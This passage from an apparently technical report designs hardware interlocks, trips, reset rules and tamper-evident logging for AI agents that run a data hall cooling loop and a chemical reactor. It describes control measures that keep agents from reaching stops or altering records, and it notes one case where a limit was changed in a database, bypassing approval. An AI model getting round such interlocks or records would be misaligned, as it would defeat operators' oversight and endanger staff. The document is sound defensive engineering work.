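Neither figure leaves a person enough time to respond. The nuclear handbook estimates that a trained crew has almost no chance of diagnosing a problem correctly within a minute. Kenexis' *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2017) advises using an automatic shutdown where the risk is significant and manual means are not enough, as is the case here. The automatic trip must come first, with manual control of the pumps and a guarded power-off as backups.

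The trip works in stages, so that a brief disturbance does not stop the computers.

| Water above its normal temperature | Time since heat removal stopped | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 21 seconds | Standby pumps start, all pumps go to full speed and the cooling valves open |
| 10 °C | 42 seconds | The computers cut their power by half |
| 15 °C | 63 seconds, or 84 if the power cut worked | Breakers disconnect the racks |
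| 20 °C | 84 seconds, or 126 if the power cut worked | Damage may begin |

Only the second stage needs software on the computers. A separate flow switch disconnects the racks within two seconds if the water stops, because the temperature stages would act too late. The chips' own thermal protection is a last resort that the design does not depend on.

The final elements are the pump contactors, the cooling valves and the rack breakers. Dedicated temperature sensors and the flow switch operate them through relays, and the agent's commands reach only the ordinary controller. If that controller or the network fails, the pumps run at a fixed high speed. It would be wrong to switch them off when communication is lost, as FLARE's interlock does with its outputs, because the hazard in FLARE's case is the machine's power supply.

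Staff use the hand switches in the hours after a failure, when they may have to run the loop without the controller. The power-off, which sits under a cover, is for fire and electric shock. It must cut the grid, generator and battery supplies to the racks, as the Strasbourg fire showed. It can follow the pattern of the offshore shutdowns Lundteigen describes, in which each level also triggers the ones below it and the most severe ends by cutting all remaining power after a delay. In the data hall, the lower level disconnects a single zone. The higher level disconnects every rack and then, after a minute, the pumps. Each rack also has a local switch that cuts its power at once, for use when someone is receiving a shock.

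After a trip, a person at the panel resets the loop once the water temperature has held steady for ten minutes, then brings the racks back in groups before the agent regains control.

A bypass may cover only one sensor or one pump at a time. While it is in force, staff hold the loop to half its normal load, which doubles the 84-second margin and partly makes up for the lost protection. A larger volume of water lengthens the margin permanently. A 400 kg buffer tank in the loop would extend it to seven minutes, which could make a trained operator a realistic second line of defence.

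The test uses electric heaters in place of computers. At 20 kW the water warms by about 2 °C in 42 seconds, which is enough to check the calculation safely. Staff then raise the load and let the water reach each stage of the trip while the agent requests minimum cooling.

### A semi-batch reactor

In a semi-batch reaction, operators load one chemical at the start and feed in the other slowly, so that cooling can remove the heat as the reaction releases it. Here an agent sets the feed rate and the reactor temperature. The reactor normally runs at 80 °C, feeding takes four hours, and the contents begin to decompose at 110 °C. If all the feed reacted at once without cooling, the batch would warm by 150 °C.

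The hazard in the chemical reactor is a runaway reaction, and the safe state is a closed feed valve with stirring and full cooling running. That choice depends on the chemistry. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated acetone plant in which the reaction absorbs heat. When the pressure there first gets too high, the interlock stops the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed on, because incoming feed helps absorb heat.

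If cooling fails while the feed is running, the reactor warms by 150 °C over 240 minutes, or about 0.6 °C a minute. It reaches the automatic trip at 90 °C after 16 minutes. The reaction continues after the feed valve closes because some of the feed has not yet reacted. At 80 °C, the unreacted feed is about 4 percent of the total, enough to add 6 °C and bring the peak temperature to about 96 °C.

If the trip fails, the operator has to close the valve before the temperature reaches 104 °C, to leave room for those 6 degrees. That allows about 22 minutes after the trip should have acted. By the estimates in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, a trained crew would fail to diagnose the problem in that time about once in a hundred cases, so a button is a worthwhile second protection here. It would be of little use in the data hall, which allows only 84 seconds.

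These figures hold only near 80 °C. A cooler reactor seems safer, but the feed reacts more slowly and accumulates. Suppose that the reaction takes 10 minutes to use up most of what is present at 80 °C, and that this time doubles with every 10 °C of cooling. If τ is that time and F is the length of the feeding period, the share of the feed still unreacted at the end of feeding is

X = (τ ÷ F) × (1 − e^(−F/τ)).

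If cooling then fails, the temperature can rise by 150 × X.

| Reactor temperature | Feeding period | Unreacted feed | Highest temperature if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 4 hours | 4% | 86 °C |
| 80 °C | 2 hours | 8% | 93 °C |
| 50 °C | 4 hours | 32% | 98 °C |
| 50 °C | 2 hours | 52% | 128 °C |

An agent could reasonably choose a lower temperature to save steam or a faster feed to save time. The reactor stays below 110 °C with either change alone, but would reach 110 °C or more with both. The high-temperature trip would not help, because the dangerous material would already be inside by the time the reactor passed 90 °C. The design therefore adds an interlock that keeps the feed valve shut below 75 °C or when the stirrer is off, and a narrow section of pipe that makes feeding take at least two hours. At 75 °C and the fastest feed the pipe allows, the reactor peaks at about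 93 °C.

*Safe-SDL* describes a more flexible limit, called a control barrier function. Let h be the difference between 110 °C and the temperature the batch would reach if cooling failed now. The controller accepts the agent's feed rate only if h would fall by no more than a fixed fraction of its current value per minute. With a fraction of 0.05 and h at 10 °C, the worst-case temperature may rise by at most 0.5 °C a minute, and the allowed rise shrinks as h does. If the cooling is off, staying within 0.5 °C a minute means slowing the feed to its five-hour rate. This method wastes less time than fixed limits, but h depends on an estimate of the unreacted feed, so the calculation belongs in the control system and cannot replace the trip.

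The final element is a spring-closed shut-off valve, separate from the valve that regulates the feed. The trip and the button also stop the feed pump, since a valve may jam. In a simulation by Vyas and Mercangöz, for example, a fault can hold a vent nearly shut when an interlock commands it to open fully. The trip has its own temperature sensor and logic, as the Kenexis handbook advises. The wired button acts downstream of that logic, and the agent has no connection to the trip or the button.

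Vyas and Mercangöz reset an interlock only after the measurement has returned past a second threshold, such as 72 °C after a trip at 75 °C, and a person or system has then requested the reset. The semi-batch reactor also needs a minimum temperature for resetting, because unreacted material would accumulate if an operator reopened the feed after the reactor had cooled to 50 °C. The operator waits until the temperature is between 75 and 85 °C, checks the stirring and the cooling, and turns a latching handle at the valve.

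Technicians can test the trip between batches, so nobody may bypass it while the feed contains reagent. According to Kenexis, bypassing safety systems has contributed significantly to past accidents. If a sensor fails mid-batch, the feed stays shut until a technician replaces the sensor.

For the test, technicians pump water through the feed line at the full rate and force the controller's output open. They warm the trip's sensor in a heated block until the valve shuts, then repeat the test with the button. They also measure the flow past the closed valve, because a valve can close on time and still leak.

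An agent could make this reactor safer by acting before it trips. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios on their simulated plant, and 18 of them ended in a plant stop when no agent intervened. Agents built on three small language models, with checks on their proposed actions, cut this to between 5 and 8. For a fourth, weaker model, checks by fixed rules cut the stops from 13 to 7, but checks by a language model raised them to 15. The simulation paused while the agents chose their actions, so these results do not show that an agent would be fast enough. In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, no single action available to the agents would have kept the plant running, and only the interlocks protected it.

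### The three designs compared

| Step | Synthesis cell | Data hall | Semi-batch reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Robot strikes someone; solvent boils or ignites | Chips overheat; fire or electric shock | Runaway reaction |
| Safe state | Robot, dosing and heating off; stirring, cooling and extraction on | Pumps at full speed, then racks off | Feed shut; stirring and full cooling on |
| Time available | Half a second for the robot; no deadline for the reaction if the dose is small | 84 seconds, or 8 if the water stops | 16 minutes to the trip, then 22 for the operator |
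| Final element | Drive power, dosing pump and valve, heater contactor | Pump contactors, cooling valves, rack breakers | Feed shut-off valve and feed pump |
| Signal path | Light curtain, temperature cut-off and button, through relays | Own sensors through relays; hand switches and guarded power-off behind | Own sensor and logic; button wired downstream |
| Reset | After a look inside the cell | At the panel, with racks returning in groups | At the valve, between 75 and 85 °C |
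| Bypass rule | None; trapped key for access | One device at a time, at half load | None while reagent is in the feed |
| Test | Full speed and load, dosing water | Heaters in place of computers | Water at full feed rate |

The designs differ mainly in how much time a person has to act. When that time is short, safety depends almost entirely on the automatic protection, and a better override button helps little. A smaller syringe, a larger water tank or a narrower pipe can give people more time, and sometimes costs less than improving reliability.

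### Procedures for all three

Anyone may press the laboratory's stop, the reactor's feed button or a rack's local switch, because using one by mistake has minor consequences. Only trained staff and the fire service may use the data hall's full power-off. The law can be stricter. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that American rules for hazardous chemical plants assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". California's refinery rule lets any employee recommend a shutdown and lets the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Those rules suit a refinery, where the order of the shutdown steps matters. A site could probably satisfy them and still let anyone close one feed valve, if a qualified operator is responsible for what follows.

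People who are allowed to press a stop button may still not do it. Perez reports that in February 2026 a man lay trapped on a Massachusetts escalator while riders walked past the stop button for more than 20 minutes. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator caught someone in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two cases are weak evidence that the campaign helped, but a sign and a yearly reminder cost little. Each button should also be labelled with what it stops. FLARE's operators relabelled theirs to avoid confusion with other systems in the building. A lamp beside the button should show that the stop has worked, or people may start improvising, as London Underground passengers did when they saw no response to their alarm.

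A named person resets the equipment on site after finding out why it stopped. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and policies and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covers when operation may resume, so each site has to write this rule itself. Möller and colleagues' system is a good model. Technicians sign in at the robot's computer with a name and PIN, through a window that has no network connection. If the same unexpected fault occurs twice in a row, the system waits for a person. The count is kept when the server restarts, so an agent cannot clear it by restarting the software.

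The hardware stops the equipment first, and a spare contact on the relay then reports the stop to the agent through a read-only input. The message should include what has stopped, whether a person or a trip stopped it, and who has to act next. Möller and colleagues include the last item in every status report so that an agent does not keep retrying while the robot waits for a technician. The site must also cancel every queued command. Otherwise a dose requested before the stop could begin as soon as someone resets the equipment. In Möller and colleagues' system, unfinished runs count as failed when a campaign ends, and the agent has to submit them again.

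If a protection fails unnoticed λ times a year and staff test it under load every T years, its average probability of failure on demand is roughly λ × T ÷ 2. For a stop that fails once in 50 years, λ is 0.02.

| Test | Average chance that the stop fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Complete test every year | 1 in 100 |
| Complete test every three months | 1 in 400 |
| Complete test every month | 1 in 1,200 |
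| Test every three months that misses a fifth of the faults, over ten years | 1 in 45 |

The last row shows why staff should test under load. A test with the robot idle or the feed line empty can miss faults such as a worn brake or a valve that cannot close against pressure. These faults stay hidden for the full ten years and outweigh all those that the frequent tests find. A complete test every three months is a reasonable start for the data hall and the reactor. Monthly tests suit the laboratory, because they are quick and people work near the robot. Staff should also test after any change to the equipment or the agent.

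The agent cannot alter the records of stops, trips, resets, bypasses and tests, or of any change to its own limits. Liu and colleagues' campaign shows why limit changes are included. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher wanted 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database, outside the approval process. The change was harmless and a person had asked for it, but the same route would let a limit be changed without anyone's approval.

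*Safe-SDL* calls for signed logs that nobody can rewrite. Möller and colleagues use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so editing or deleting a line breaks the chain from that point on. But anyone able to rewrite the whole file could recompute all the fingerprints, so the site should copy the latest one every hour to a device the agent cannot reach. For stops and trips, a small recorder wired to the relay contacts is better still, because it records what the equipment did even if the software's log is wrong.
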